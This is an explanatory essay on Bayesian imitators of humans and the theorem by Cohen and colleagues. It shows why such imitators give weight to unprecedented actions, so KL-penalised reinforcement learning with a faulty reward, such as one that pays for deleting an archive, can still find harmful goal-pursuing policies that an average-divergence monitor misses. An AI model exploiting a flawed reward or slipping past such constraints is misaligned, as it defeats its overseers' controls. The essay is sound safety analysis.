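# Why a Bayesian imitator of humans must give weight to actions no human has taken

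## What a Bayesian imitator of humans is

A Bayesian imitator of humans predicts what a person will do next by considering many possible explanations of that person's behaviour and averaging their predictions. It can also act by drawing an action at random from its prediction, carrying it out, observing the result, and predicting again. If its predictions are good, it behaves roughly as the person would have. This makes imitation attractive to people who worry about advanced AI, because a machine that does only what a sensible human would do seems about as dangerous as that human.

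Suppose the imitator starts by giving some probability to each of a very wide range of explanations for a person's behavior. Some of these will fit everything the person has ever done but predict that, in a situation the person has never met, they will take an action no human has taken. Because these explanations fit the record, they keep some probability, and so does the action. We need formal tools to work out whether that probability is large enough to matter and which actions it falls on.

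The demonstrator is the human whose actions the imitator predicts, or a group of humans, such as several people taking turns at one computer. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of actions and observations. It needn't involve goals or reasons, and can simply be a list of probabilities for every possible history. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) treat the history as one long sequence in which humans choose the first stretch of actions and the imitator predicts from there on. They trust those humans only to avoid the particular bad outcomes one is worried about.

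A hypothesis is one candidate for the demonstrator's policy. Before seeing any actions, the imitator gives each hypothesis a prior weight, and the weights sum to one (or less, which causes no problems here). After each action, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the action, then rescales the weights to sum to one. These new weights are called posterior weights.

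### A small update

Suppose a worker can either reply to each incoming message or forward it to a supervisor. The imitator gives equal prior weight to two hypotheses, one that the worker replies nine times in ten and the other that the worker replies half the time. The worker then replies to three messages and forwards the fourth.

| Actions so far | Weight of "nine in ten" | Weight of "half the time" | Predicted chance of a reply next |
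|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| reply | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| reply, reply | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| reply, reply, reply | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| reply, reply, reply, forward | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.72 |

The last column is the Bayes mixture, which is the imitator's actual prediction: each hypothesis's probability for the action, counted by its posterior weight, and summed. In symbols, with $h$ for the history, $a$ for the next action, $\nu$ for a hypothesis and $w$ for its weight,

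$$\xi(a\mid h)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu\mid h)\,\nu(a\mid h).$$

In the last row that is 0.54 × 0.9 + 0.46 × 0.5, or about 0.72. The single forwarded message removed most of the weight that "nine in ten" had gained from three replies, because "nine in ten" gave forwarding a probability of only 0.1.

The imitator never settles on a single hypothesis. A hypothesis that predicts poorly loses weight, but its weight reaches zero only if an observation flatly contradicts it. A third hypothesis, "the worker always replies", would have had the most weight after three messages, but its weight would have dropped to zero permanently when the fourth got no reply.

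### Programs, bits and the universal prior

Both hypotheses in the table give zero probability to any third kind of action. If the worker could also delete the whole archive of messages, the mixture would never put any weight on that action. This apparent safety is only a side effect of the short list of hypotheses. A serious imitator needs a list long enough to include a correct description of how a human acts, and nobody can write that list by hand.

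In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed including every computable hypothesis and giving the simpler ones more weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) connects this idea with two much older maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that agrees with the observations, and William of Ockham preferred the simplest one that does.

Simplicity here means program length. A program for a policy takes in a history and returns a probability for each possible next action. The policy "reply nine times in ten" needs only a very short program. A program that reproduced how one particular person answers mail, with all their memories and moods, would be enormous, but if human behaviour is computable, it would still be a finite string of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a policy, written $K$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The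 same measure applies to numbers, functions and sets.

The universal prior then gives a hypothesis the weight $2^{-K}$ (Hutter, 2006, *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*), so each extra bit of program halves the weight. The halving comes from treating programs as if they were written by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance of getting one particular ten-bit program is 1 in 1,024, and for an eleven-bit program it is 1 in 2,048. The weights must also sum to at most one, even though there are infinitely many programs. They do so because Hutter uses a type of machine on which no valid program is the beginning of another. For instance, if the programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111, their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which sum to exactly one and leave no room for a fifth program.

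Twenty extra bits cut a hypothesis's weight to about a millionth. This is less severe than it sounds, because twenty bits is very little code, equal to two and a half characters of ordinary text.

Program length depends on the programming language. Suppose the shortest program for some policy takes 5,000 bits in language A. In language B, we can write an interpreter for A and append the same 5,000 bits, so the shortest program in B is at most 5,000 bits plus the length of the interpreter. The interpreter is the same for every policy, and the same argument applies from B to A. Changing the language therefore changes the length of each policy's shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, and its prior weight by at most a fixed factor.

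The fixed constant can still be large. Hutter considers 100 reasonable, and "maybe even $2^{30}$", but not $2^{500}$. A shift of 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of about $10^{30}$. Results stated in terms of $K$ are therefore useful for comparing long programs with short ones and for seeing what happens as data accumulates, but much less useful for determining an actual probability.

There is also no general procedure for computing $K$. One can approach it from above by finding shorter and shorter programs, but without ever knowing whether the shortest has been found. Nobody can run an imitator with the universal prior. It is an ideal to reason about, which Cohen and colleagues call "a formalism for unbelievably careful and open-minded probabilistic reasoning".

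### Measuring how far apart two policies are

The standard measure of the gap between two policies is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a single choice of action,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}.$$

This is the expected logarithm of the ratio of $\pi$'s probability for an action to $\rho$'s, when $\pi$ chooses the action. If an onlooker doesn't know which policy is acting, and it is $\pi$, the KL divergence is the average evidence for $\pi$ that each action provides. These amounts add up over a sequence of actions. The unit is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat for natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Ten nats, or a little over 14 bits, correspond to a probability ratio of $e^{10}$, about 22,026.

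KL divergence depends heavily on the order of the two policies. Suppose the worker always replies to a certain kind of message, and an imitator gives the reply a probability of 0.999 and deleting the archive a probability of 0.001. Then KL(worker‖imitator) is $\log_2(1/0.999)$, or 0.0014 bits, so the imitation is nearly perfect by that measure. For a policy that always deletes the archive, the divergence from the imitator, KL(deleter‖imitator), is $\log_2 1000$, about 10 bits or 6.9 nats. Its divergence from the worker is infinite, because the worker never deletes the archive.

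Training an imitator on the worker's actions reduces KL(worker‖imitator). The best-known guarantee for Bayesian prediction bounds the same quantity. Hutter shows that, if the true policy is among the hypotheses, the imitator's total expected divergence from it over an unlimited future is at most $K \ln 2$ nats, where $K$ is the complexity of the true policy. For a demonstrator whose shortest program takes a million bits, the bound is about 693,000 nats across every prediction the imitator will ever make about that demonstrator. Although strong, this bound does not limit the deleter's divergence from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues show more generally that a policy and a demonstrator can each be arbitrarily close to the same imitator while the policy's divergence from the demonstrator is infinite.

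### Why it matters what the imitator leaves open

The weight an imitator gives to actions no human has taken matters because developers use imitators as starting points for another kind of training, and to constrain that training. It would matter little if people only sampled from imitators, since an event with a chance of one in a thousand, or one in a billion, seldom happens.

A base model is a language model that its developers have trained only to predict text. Humans wrote most of that text, so a base model is in effect an imitator of humans, though not an explicitly Bayesian one. Developers then commonly apply reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model so that its outputs earn a higher score, or reward. The reward is usually an imperfect stand-in for what the developers want, and hard enough optimisation will find the imperfections. The usual countermeasure, as the textbook *Deep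 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, is to subtract a penalty in proportion to the KL divergence from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the known exact solution to this problem, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each output by $e^{\text{reward}/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the imitator from the example is the reference, and a faulty reward gives deleting the archive one point more than replying. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the odds on deletion go up by a factor of 22,026, from 999 to 1 against to about 22 to 1 in favour. With $\lambda$ at 1, the factor is only 2.7 and the chance of deletion stays under 0.3 per cent, but training can then hardly use a one-point reward to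 improve the policy either.

No reward could outweigh the penalty on an action to which the reference gives a probability of exactly zero. Language models seldom offer that protection. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, notes that they usually give every token (the word fragments in which they write) a nonzero probability, although the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small. The penalty on any action the imitator hasn't ruled out is therefore finite, and a large enough reward can outweigh it. *ARMOR* (2026), an experimental study of the penalty, describes much the same weakness, in which a model collapses onto a few "shortcut" behaviours and incurs little penalty because the reference already gives them some probability.

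Not all cutting-edge language models in 2025 and 2026 were reinforcement learners with a KL penalty towards a purely predictive base policy. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge models were, and Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) kept the sentence in the version they published under the same title the following July.

The reference is often a base model that has been trained further. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual choice as the supervised fine-tuned model, which has been trained on selected example answers. This model is still an imitator, but of a narrower set of demonstrations, so the argument carries over with some adjustment. In *ARMOR*, the reference is the best model that reinforcement learning has produced so far. A penalty for moving away from that model limits further drift but does not correct drift that has already happened.

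Some recipes have also dropped the penalty, mostly for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. *BFS-PO* (2026) compares two popular training algorithms, GRPO, which penalises divergence from the frozen model from before reinforcement learning began, and DAPO, which removes that penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an openly documented language model, removed it "as a common practice" and reported neither over-optimisation nor instability as a result. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) removed it because the reference model would not fit in the memory of two graphics processors alongside the model in training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty but varies its strength by subject, and notes that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics. Yet *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), from the same month as *Olmo 3*, calls this kind of penalty, known as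 KL regularisation, "ubiquitous" in the reinforcement learning of language models.

The penalty is probably still a standard tool, but no longer a universal one. It seems easiest to give up where a program can check the answer, since such a reward leaves less to exploit, though *Olmo 3* also went without it in general domains. These are all published recipes, and we can infer little from them about closed frontier models.

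The imitator's leftover probability still matters without the penalty, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model sometimes does, and early in training that depends largely on the base model. DAPO still limits how far a single update can move the policy, but the limit is relative to the policy of a moment before. At the setting which *BFS-PO* quotes, an output's probability can rise by about 28 per cent per round before the objective stops rewarding the increase, so 28 such rounds would multiply it by about a thousand. A KL penalty towards the imitator at least penalises the policy's total distance from the imitator.

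### Where the argument comes from

In a 2019 online discussion about whether many fast imitations of humans could head off dangerous AI, participants disagreed about whether a Bayesian predictor would immediately discard hypotheses of dangerous planning. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, written by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda in 2021 and published in a journal the next year, proposed an imitator that asks the human for help when it is uncertain. The 2024 paper, by Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, turned the doubt about ordinary Bayesian imitation into a theorem. The theorem bounds how much KL divergence a policy needs to pursue a simple goal almost optimally after something unprecedented has happened. The paper also included a small experiment with a real language model and proposed the 2021 imitator as a remedy. It appeared in the proceedings of the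 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025.

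## How an action nobody has taken gets probability

A predictor may give some probability to an action it has never seen because the demonstrator acts at random. A clerk who randomly leaves one letter in a thousand unanswered may well answer the first five hundred. A perfect predictor would still assign a probability of 0.1 per cent to the next letter going unanswered, and lowering that figure would make its predictions worse.

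The software can also give probability to an action nobody has taken. Most language models compute a score for each possible output and turn the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises the number $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. Since $e$ to any finite power is positive, no output gets exactly zero. With two possible outputs and scores of 20 and 0, the lower-scoring one gets a probability of about two in a billion. Older language models, which counted words, used a similar method called smoothing, in which the programmer added a small number to every count so that a word missing from the data would not get zero probability.

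Or the predictor may not know which policy the demonstrator follows. Suppose the clerk's policy is to answer every letter, whatever happens. Anyone who knew this would give an unanswered letter zero probability. A predictor that has only watched him work has to divide its probability among policies that all fit what he has done so far but differ in what he would do later.

We can tell these causes apart by imagining that the predictor is given the demonstrator's true policy. The probability due to ignorance would disappear, but a real chance of one in a thousand would remain, and softmax would still produce its two in a billion. The argument of Cohen and colleagues needs only ignorance, so it holds even if their hypotheses assign exact zeros and the demonstrator is arbitrarily reliable.

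### A clerk and a flood alarm

A clerk has answered all 1,000 of the letters that have reached his desk. The flood alarm in his building has never sounded. An imitator considers three hypotheses about him:

- A ("always", prior weight 0.90): he answers every letter.
- B ("bolts", prior weight 0.01): he answers every letter until the flood alarm first sounds, then walks out and answers nothing more.
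- D ("drops a few", prior weight 0.09): he answers each letter with probability 0.99, alarm or no alarm.

A and B gave each of the 1,000 answers a probability of 1. D gave the whole record a probability of 0.99 to the power 1,000, which is about 0.00004. Multiplying by the prior weights gives 0.90 for A, 0.01 for B and 0.000004 for D, and dividing each product by their sum gives the last row of the table.

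| Letters answered | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of D | Chance he leaves the next letter, no alarm | Chance he leaves it, alarm just sounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.00% | 9% | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 92 |
| 100 | 95.5% | 1.06% | 3.5% | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 91 |
| 500 | 98.8% | 1.10% | 0.06% | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 91 |
| 1,000 | 98.9% | 1.10% | 0.0004% | 1 in 23 million | 1 in 91 |

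The clerk's perfect record has made a missed letter on an ordinary day about 20,000 times less likely, but it has done nothing to the chance that he leaves a letter when the alarm first sounds. B's weight rose from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent because B gained a share of the weight D lost. With D gone, A and B share all the weight at 90 to 1, so more evidence of this kind can't raise B's weight any further.

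The thousand letters tested D, which predicted that about ten would go unanswered, but they didn't test B, because none arrived during a flood.

### What the record cannot separate

The general rule follows from the way Bayesian updating works. For any two hypotheses and any history $h$,

$$\frac{w(B\mid h)}{w(A\mid h)}=\frac{w(B)}{w(A)}\times\frac{B(h)}{A(h)},$$

where $A(h)$ and $B(h)$ are the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave to the actions in the history. If these are equal, the last fraction is 1 and the ratio of the weights stays where it was before any data. Hypotheses that gave the past the same probability keep their prior ratio, however long that past is.

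B is a switching hypothesis, which copies another hypothesis (here A) until a stated event first happens and then follows a different policy. Cohen and colleagues define an event as any set of possible histories, so it need not be something in the surroundings, like an alarm. Their example is the set of histories after which the next action will probably result in an email to the White House.

When the alarm sounds, A still outweighs B by 90 to 1. In the formal setting, the imitator keeps separate weights for predicting actions and for predicting observations, and only actions change the weights that matter here. A and B now disagree for the first time. The clerk's next action would probably show which is right, but an imitator that has to act at that moment does not have this evidence yet.

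This happens only if the switching hypothesis is in the imitator's class, has a prior weight above zero, and fits the past. To keep its full ratio to A, the hypothesis must give each past action the same probability as A did. If it gave each one slightly less, the ratio would shrink with every letter, as D's did.

An imitator with the universal prior meets all of these conditions, while one with a short hand-written list of policies may fail any of them. The universal prior's class contains every computable policy, so it also contains versions of those policies with an "if" statement added to switch behavior after some event. It gives every policy in the class a nonzero weight. The switching version fits the past exactly as well as the original because it runs the original until the event happens.

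The amount of probability that reaches the action then has a simple lower limit. The mixture is a sum of terms, none of them negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

$$\xi(a\mid h)\;\ge\; w(\nu\mid h)\,\nu(a\mid h).$$

This property is called dominance. When the alarm sounds, B has a weight of 0.011 and gives an unanswered letter a probability of 1, so the imitator must give that outcome a probability of at least 0.011, no matter how low a probability A gives it.

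In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) calls dominance the most important property of the mixture. He sees it as an advantage because it implies the limit on the imitator's total divergence from the true policy. He shows that when the true policy is deterministic and has prior weight $w$, the probabilities the mixture puts on wrong actions sum to at most $\ln(1/w)$ over an unlimited future.

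If A is true of the clerk, the guarantee limits the total error to $\ln(1/0.9)$, or about 0.105. If the alarm ever sounds, the error reaches nearly all of that limit. D accounts for about 0.094, mostly over the first few hundred letters, and B for 0.011, all at the moment of the alarm. The guarantee doesn't restrict when the error occurs, so an imitator can satisfy it and still give more than 1 per cent probability to a walkout that this clerk would never stage.

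### Grue and Cromwell's rule

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to raise much the same difficulty about induction in general. An emerald is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and finds it green, or if nobody examines it before that date and it is blue. Until that date, every emerald that anyone has examined and found green is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the record equally well, but they imply different colours for any emerald first examined after the date.

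In *No Model, No Inference*, Elliott Sober applies Bayes' rule to the puzzle. Both generalisations imply that the emeralds examined so far would be green, so the observations raise the probability of both, and whichever was more probable before is still more probable afterwards. Sober prefers to measure support by the size of the rise, and by that measure "green" gains more, but only because it was more probable to begin with. Likewise, in the clerk's case, A gained almost nine percentage points and B a tenth of a point, but both grew by the same factor, about 1.1.

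Something other than the record has to break the tie. Sober suggests that we expect emeralds to be alike in colour because we think they share a physical structure and that structure determines colour, and that these beliefs already involve assumptions about the future. He also doubts that anyone can justify a prior probability for such hypotheses from first principles.

The universal prior is one way of choosing anyway. In ordinary vocabulary, "grue" takes longer to define than "green", so the grue hypothesis needs a longer program and gets less weight. Goodman pointed out that this depends on the vocabulary, because green would be the complicated colour for someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen". But translating between vocabularies, like translating between programming languages, adds only a fixed number of bits to the program, so both hypotheses keep a positive weight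 in either vocabulary.

If the designer gives B a prior weight of zero, no evidence can ever raise it, because Bayes' rule updates a prior by multiplying it. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, the statistician Dennis Lindley (1980) thought it unreasonable to keep rejecting a hypothesis despite strong evidence for it. He proposed an extra axiom that when a quantity can take only finitely many values, none of them should have probability zero.

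Lindley suggested naming the rule against assigning probabilities of 0 or 1 after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 asked the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". *Musicians, drunks, and Oliver Cromwell* (Cook, 2008) quotes the plea in full and gives the example of a person who is certain that no drunk can predict coin flips. That person must stay certain however many flips the drunk gets right. Lindley exempts matters of logic, such as the millionth digit of π, which a calculation can settle.

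A clerk walking out during a flood is logically possible, so Cromwell's rule requires the imitator to give B some weight. The rule exists so that evidence can change the imitator's beliefs. But a Bayesian imitator can learn that the clerk has left only if it already gave B some weight, and that same weight puts probability on his leaving before anyone has seen him do it.

### The objection that people do not switch at random

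Someone who watches people for long enough learns general patterns in their behavior, such as that a first snowfall, a new manager or a change of software seldom makes a clerk do anything bizarre. A capable imitator ought to learn this too. It could then assign lower probability to every hypothesis in which people change their behavior for no good reason, including those in which the change follows an event that hasn't happened yet.

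Suppose the imitator has three hypotheses about office staff. On the "steady" hypothesis (prior 0.5), nobody ever walks out when something new happens. On the "jumpy" hypothesis (prior 0.499), there is a one in ten chance of a walkout each time something new happens. On the third hypothesis (prior 0.001), staff are steady except that they walk out at the first flood alarm. At the start, the chance of a walkout at the first flood alarm is about 5 per cent, nearly all of it due to the jumpy hypothesis.

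The imitator then sees a hundred new events, none of them a flood, and nobody walks out. The jumpy hypothesis gave that record a probability of 0.9 to the power 100, about 0.00003, so it loses almost all its weight. The chance of a walkout at the first flood alarm falls to 0.2 per cent. A million more such events would leave that chance at 0.2 per cent, because the steady hypothesis and its version with the flood exception give every one of them the same probability.

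The imitator learns that people are steady, which cuts the chance of a walkout by a factor of about 25, but the chance then stops falling. The imitator might also learn something more general, for example that rules about staff that have held through a hundred kinds of surprise also hold through the next kind, but that hypothesis also has a version with an exception for floods.

The proof by Cohen and colleagues modifies every program that predicts the demonstrator, however much psychology the program contains. The modified version runs the original program until event E happens, then runs some other policy. This adds at most a fixed number of bits, the same for every program. A better theory of human nature gains weight as it predicts well, but until E happens its modified version gains in proportion and never falls below a fixed fraction of the original's weight. That fraction depends on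 how many bits it takes to describe the event and the new policy.

The universal prior depends only on a program's length in bits, and an "if" statement adds the same length whether the theory it modifies is good or bad. A critic could reply that the better theory explains why people don't switch, so an exception to it deserves less credit than an exception to a crude theory. Many people would probably agree, but a designer who wanted to apply that view would have to choose a different prior.

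### What a narrower list gives up

The simplest such choice is to leave switching hypotheses off the list, which here means removing B and giving its 1 per cent to A. The change is hardly noticeable while the alarm stays silent. When the alarm sounds, the clerk leaves the building. The first unanswered letter contradicts A, whose weight drops to zero, leaving only D. The imitator then predicts with 99 per cent confidence that the clerk will answer the next letter, and it makes the same prediction for each later letter. If B had been on the list, a single unanswered letter would have raised its weight above 99.999 per cent.

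If the designer had also left out D, A would be the only hypothesis. Because A gave zero probability to what just happened, Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, and the imitator could not update. Ockham's razor, in the strict form that Rathmanner and Hutter describe, leads to the same problem because it keeps only one theory.

Lindley shows how hard it is to know when a list of models is long enough. Suppose an observer predicting a string of zeros and ones is certain that it comes from a fair coin. After a hundred zeros, the observer still gives a 1 a probability of one half. An observer who allows for a biased coin can learn to expect zeros, but goes back to one half when the string alternates 0, 1, 0, 1. A model in which each digit depends on the one before it can predict the alternating string, but not a repeating 0, 1, 1. Each model gives no weight to the pattern that the next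 one captures.

The formal guarantees are also lost if the class leaves out the truth. Hutter gives the usual guideline that the class should be small but large enough to contain the truth. If B is the truth and has a prior weight of $w = 0.01$, the probability that the mixture puts on wrong actions adds up to at most $\ln(1/w) = \ln 100$, or about 4.6, over the whole future. If B has no weight, $\ln(1/w)$ is infinite and the bound sets no limit.

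B could easily be true. People do leave buildings when alarms sound, and a prior of 1 per cent was, if anything, too low. Unprecedented situations are also more common than the flood example suggests. Cohen and colleagues mention self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering road conditions missing from their enormous datasets. Leaving B out makes the imitator's predictions worse. When the imitator is also the reference for a KL penalty, and no other hypothesis allows for walking out, no reward can make the trained policy leave a flooding building.

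The designer would like a list of hypotheses that keeps "walks out when the flood alarm sounds" and drops "deletes the archive when the flood alarm sounds". The thousand letters don't help, since both hypotheses fit them perfectly. Somebody would have to go through every possible reaction to every possible event and strike out the ones no sensible person would have.

As a practical compromise, Lindley accepted using a simple model while its probability is close to one and abandoning it when the data look wrong. If the model has probability $\varepsilon$ of being false, using it alone changes any prediction by less than $2\varepsilon$. This works for a scientist, who can stop after a surprise and build a wider model, but less well for an imitator that has to act when the surprise occurs.

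A designer could also keep B but give it a tiny weight, which slows learning less than one might expect. Suppose B starts at one in a trillion, with the rest of its original weight going to A. After the alarm, the first unanswered letter eliminates A, and by the fourth B has overtaken D and holds about 96 per cent of the weight. But the imitator has to see the clerk himself leave those four letters unanswered, and it can't once it has taken over his desk. The designer would also want tiny weights for the harmful switches and ordinary weights for the sensible ones, which again requires the list. With the universal prior, the designer can't adjust any weights once the programming language is fixed.

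## How large the probability is

The example simply assumed a prior weight of 1 per cent for the clerk's walkout. With the universal prior, program length determines the weight, so one can estimate it from how much code a switch adds. Cohen and colleagues do this in their Theorem 1 for switches to a policy that pursues some goal almost as well as possible.

### What the theorem states

Suppose an event E, such as the flood alarm, happens for the first time at time t, after a history h. A utility function U gives each complete history, up to some final time m, a score between 0 and 1. U could be total reward, and the reward could be badly chosen. For example, the office might put the imitator in charge of the mail and score it on free disk space, so that deleting the archive earns a high reward.

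The value of a policy is the average score it would get from h onwards if the policy chose the actions and the imitator's own model of the world supplied the observations. $V^*$ is the highest value any policy can reach from h. Pick any target v below $V^*$. According to the theorem, there is a policy π with a value above v for which

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\;<\;\Delta\ \text{bits},\qquad \Delta = K(E)+K(U)+K(v\,\xi(h))+d.$$

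Here ξ is the Bayes mixture. The divergence covers every action from t to m, whatever observations the policy receives along the way. $K(E)$ is the length of the shortest program that recognises the event, and $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes the utility function. $K(v\,\xi(h))$ is the length of the shortest program that computes the product of the target, $v$, and the probability that the mixture gave to the history, $\xi(h)$. The constant d is the same for every event, utility function, target and final time.

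No term on the right-hand side describes the demonstrator, so the bound is the same for a careful clerk and a reckless one. The amount of training data doesn't appear in it directly either.

### The proof

Adding a switch to any program s that predicts the clerk's actions gives a new program, s′, which runs s until E happens and then follows a policy that it finds by searching.

The search uses an optimiser, a program that takes a computing limit c and returns a policy whose value approaches $V^*$ as c grows. Cohen and colleagues prove that such a program exists. The search raises c until the policy's value passes a target, then stops. It needs a target because it can only estimate values from below. For example, it can establish that a policy is worth at least 0.8, but it cannot rule out that some policy is worth 0.9.

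The factor ξ(h) has a similar cause. To forecast what an action will lead to, the imitator weights each hypothesis about the world by its posterior probability, which requires dividing by ξ(h), the probability of what it has observed so far. A program can approach ξ(h) from below but can't compute it exactly. The search therefore skips the division, which leaves every value multiplied by ξ(h), so it has to multiply the target by ξ(h) too.

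The new program contains s, a recogniser for E, the function U, the number vξ(h), and some code that combines them. It is at most Δ bits longer than s, so its prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of s. As with the clerk's switching hypothesis, the ratio of the two weights is unchanged when the alarm sounds.

Every program in the class has a modified version of this kind, and all the modified versions follow the same policy after E. Each has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of its original, and the posterior weights of the originals sum to one, so the weights of the modified versions sum to at least $2^{-\Delta}$. This bound doesn't depend on how many bits it takes to describe the clerk. A single modified program would give a very weak bound, because a program that predicts a human being might take a million bits, and $2^{-\Delta}$ of its prior weight would be next to nothing.

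By dominance, the mixture then gives any sequence of future actions $a_t,\dots,a_m$ at least that fraction of the probability π gives it:

$$\xi(a_t\dots a_m\mid h)\;\ge\;2^{-\Delta}\,\pi(a_t\dots a_m\mid h).$$

(The formula omits the condition on the observations, which is the same on both sides.) The ratio of π's probability to the mixture's is therefore at most $2^{\Delta}$, and its base-2 logarithm is at most Δ. The KL divergence is the average of that logarithm, so it is also at most Δ.

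So if a developer allows up to Δ bits of divergence, the best policy within that limit is worth at least as much as π. The constraint does not stop an optimiser strong enough to find that policy.

### Bits, nats and odds

| Bits added by the switch | Least probability of the new course of action | KL divergence in nats, at most | Same length as plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 6.9 | about 1 character |
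| 20 | 1 in 1 million | 13.9 | 2.5 characters |
| 30 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 20.8 | just under 4 characters |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 69.3 | 12.5 characters |
| 1,000 | 9 × 10⁻³⁰² | 693 | 125 characters |

Converting bits to nats means multiplying by the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693). The theorem as Cohen and colleagues printed it in 2024 divides by log 2 instead. If the logarithm is base 2, this makes no difference, because log 2 is 1. If it is natural, 30 added bits give a limit of 43.3 nats, whereas the proof supports 20.8. The printed bound is then still true, but about twice as loose as it needs to be.

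### A one-time cost

The smallest probability in the table applies to the whole future course of action. If a policy deletes ten thousand files after the alarm, the billion-to-one odds against it apply once, not separately to each file.

Suppose the imitator assigns weight $2^{-30}$ to the hypothesis that the clerk will delete one file after another once the alarm sounds. All its other hypotheses give each deletion an independent chance of 1 in 1,000. A trained policy now starts deleting files, and the imitator updates on each action as if the clerk had taken it.

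| Deletion | Chance the imitator gave it | Cost in bits | Total so far | Weight of the switch afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.10% | 9.97 | 9.97 | 0.0001% |
| 2nd | 0.10% | 9.96 | 19.93 | 0.09% |
| 3rd | 0.19% | 9.02 | 28.95 | 48% |
| 4th | 48% | 1.05 | 30.00 | 99.9% |
| 5th | 99.9% | 0.002 | 30.00 | 99.9999% |

After four deletions, the imitator assigns nearly all its probability to another deletion, so each further one adds almost nothing to the total. The total can never rise meaningfully above 30 bits, however many files there are. Over 20,000 deletions, that averages 0.0015 bits each, which would look like near-perfect imitation to anyone who monitored only the average.

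The effect on training can be large. Suppose the faulty reward gives 0.1 points per deletion and the penalty strength λ is 0.1. Without the switching hypothesis, each deletion would incur a penalty of 6.9 nats, or 0.69 points, which always exceeds its reward. With the hypothesis, the penalty for the whole course of action is 20.8 nats, or 2.08 points, so the total reward exceeds the penalty from the 21st deletion onwards. Cohen and colleagues saw a similar up-front penalty when they trained a real language model under a KL limit.

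The policy can copy the imitator exactly until the event, which leaves its whole budget available at that point. It loses whatever utility it could have earned in the meantime, so Cohen and colleagues apply this strategy to goals that don't require urgent action.

### How much the constant hides

Cohen and colleagues call d a small constant, roughly the length of the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements. That code would fill at least a page in an ordinary programming language. A page of 2,000 characters is 16,000 bits as plain text, or about 11,000 nats. Even if compression removed four-fifths of it, more than 2,000 nats would remain. The limits in their language-model experiment were only 10 and 20 nats (20 nats is about 29 bits).

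In a programming language with search and Bayes' rule built in, d would shrink to a few bits. The definition of the universal prior leaves the choice of language open, so the theorem doesn't determine whether the switch takes 30 bits or 3,000. The figure of 30 is an illustration, and no one has calculated Δ for an actual event and goal.

However, $2^{-\Delta}$ is a minimum that comes from one way of building the switch, and the true probability may be far higher. People plan, so a good program for predicting office workers probably contains some planning code already, and a switch could reuse that code by adding only a short reference to it. The proof can't rest on this because it has to hold for every program in the class, including those with no planning code.

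If the clerk's true policy never deletes the archive and has posterior weight w, the imitator's probability of deleting it is at most 1 − w. For example, if w is 99 per cent, all the actions the clerk would never take have a combined probability of at most 1 per cent. This maximum may be hundreds of orders of magnitude larger than the theorem's minimum, and where the probability falls between them depends on the details of the prior.

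### Value according to whom

The theorem guarantees a high value only according to the imitator's own model of the world. That model has learned mostly from the results of sensible human actions, and it has hardly been tested on what happens when someone deletes an archive during a flood. After a new event, the imitator is uncertain how the world will behave for the same reason it is uncertain how the clerk will behave. A policy could therefore be almost optimal according to the model but achieve very little in reality.

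This limits conclusions about success more than conclusions about safety, since a policy can delete the archive without gaining anything by it. But the theorem doesn't show that the policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues assume a setting in which any policy close enough to the optimum is unacceptably risky, and argue separately that such settings are common.

### The term that depends on the history

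The number vξ(h) is harder to assess. Cohen and colleagues note that simple patterns in how well the imitator predicts could shorten the number's program, and that v can be tuned to make the product a simple number. They don't estimate how the term grows as the history gets longer. The rough calculation below is not in their paper.

Suppose the mixture assigned the history so far, h, a probability ξ(h) of about $2^{-n}$, so the history carries about n bits of surprise. If each observation adds about the same amount, n is proportional to the length of the history. The target v has to be below $V^*$ but reasonably close to it. Some power of two always lies below $V^*\xi(h)$ and is at least half as large, so setting vξ(h) to that power guarantees at least half the best possible value. Each extra bit of precision about halves the shortfall, and seven extra bits bring it under 1 per cent.

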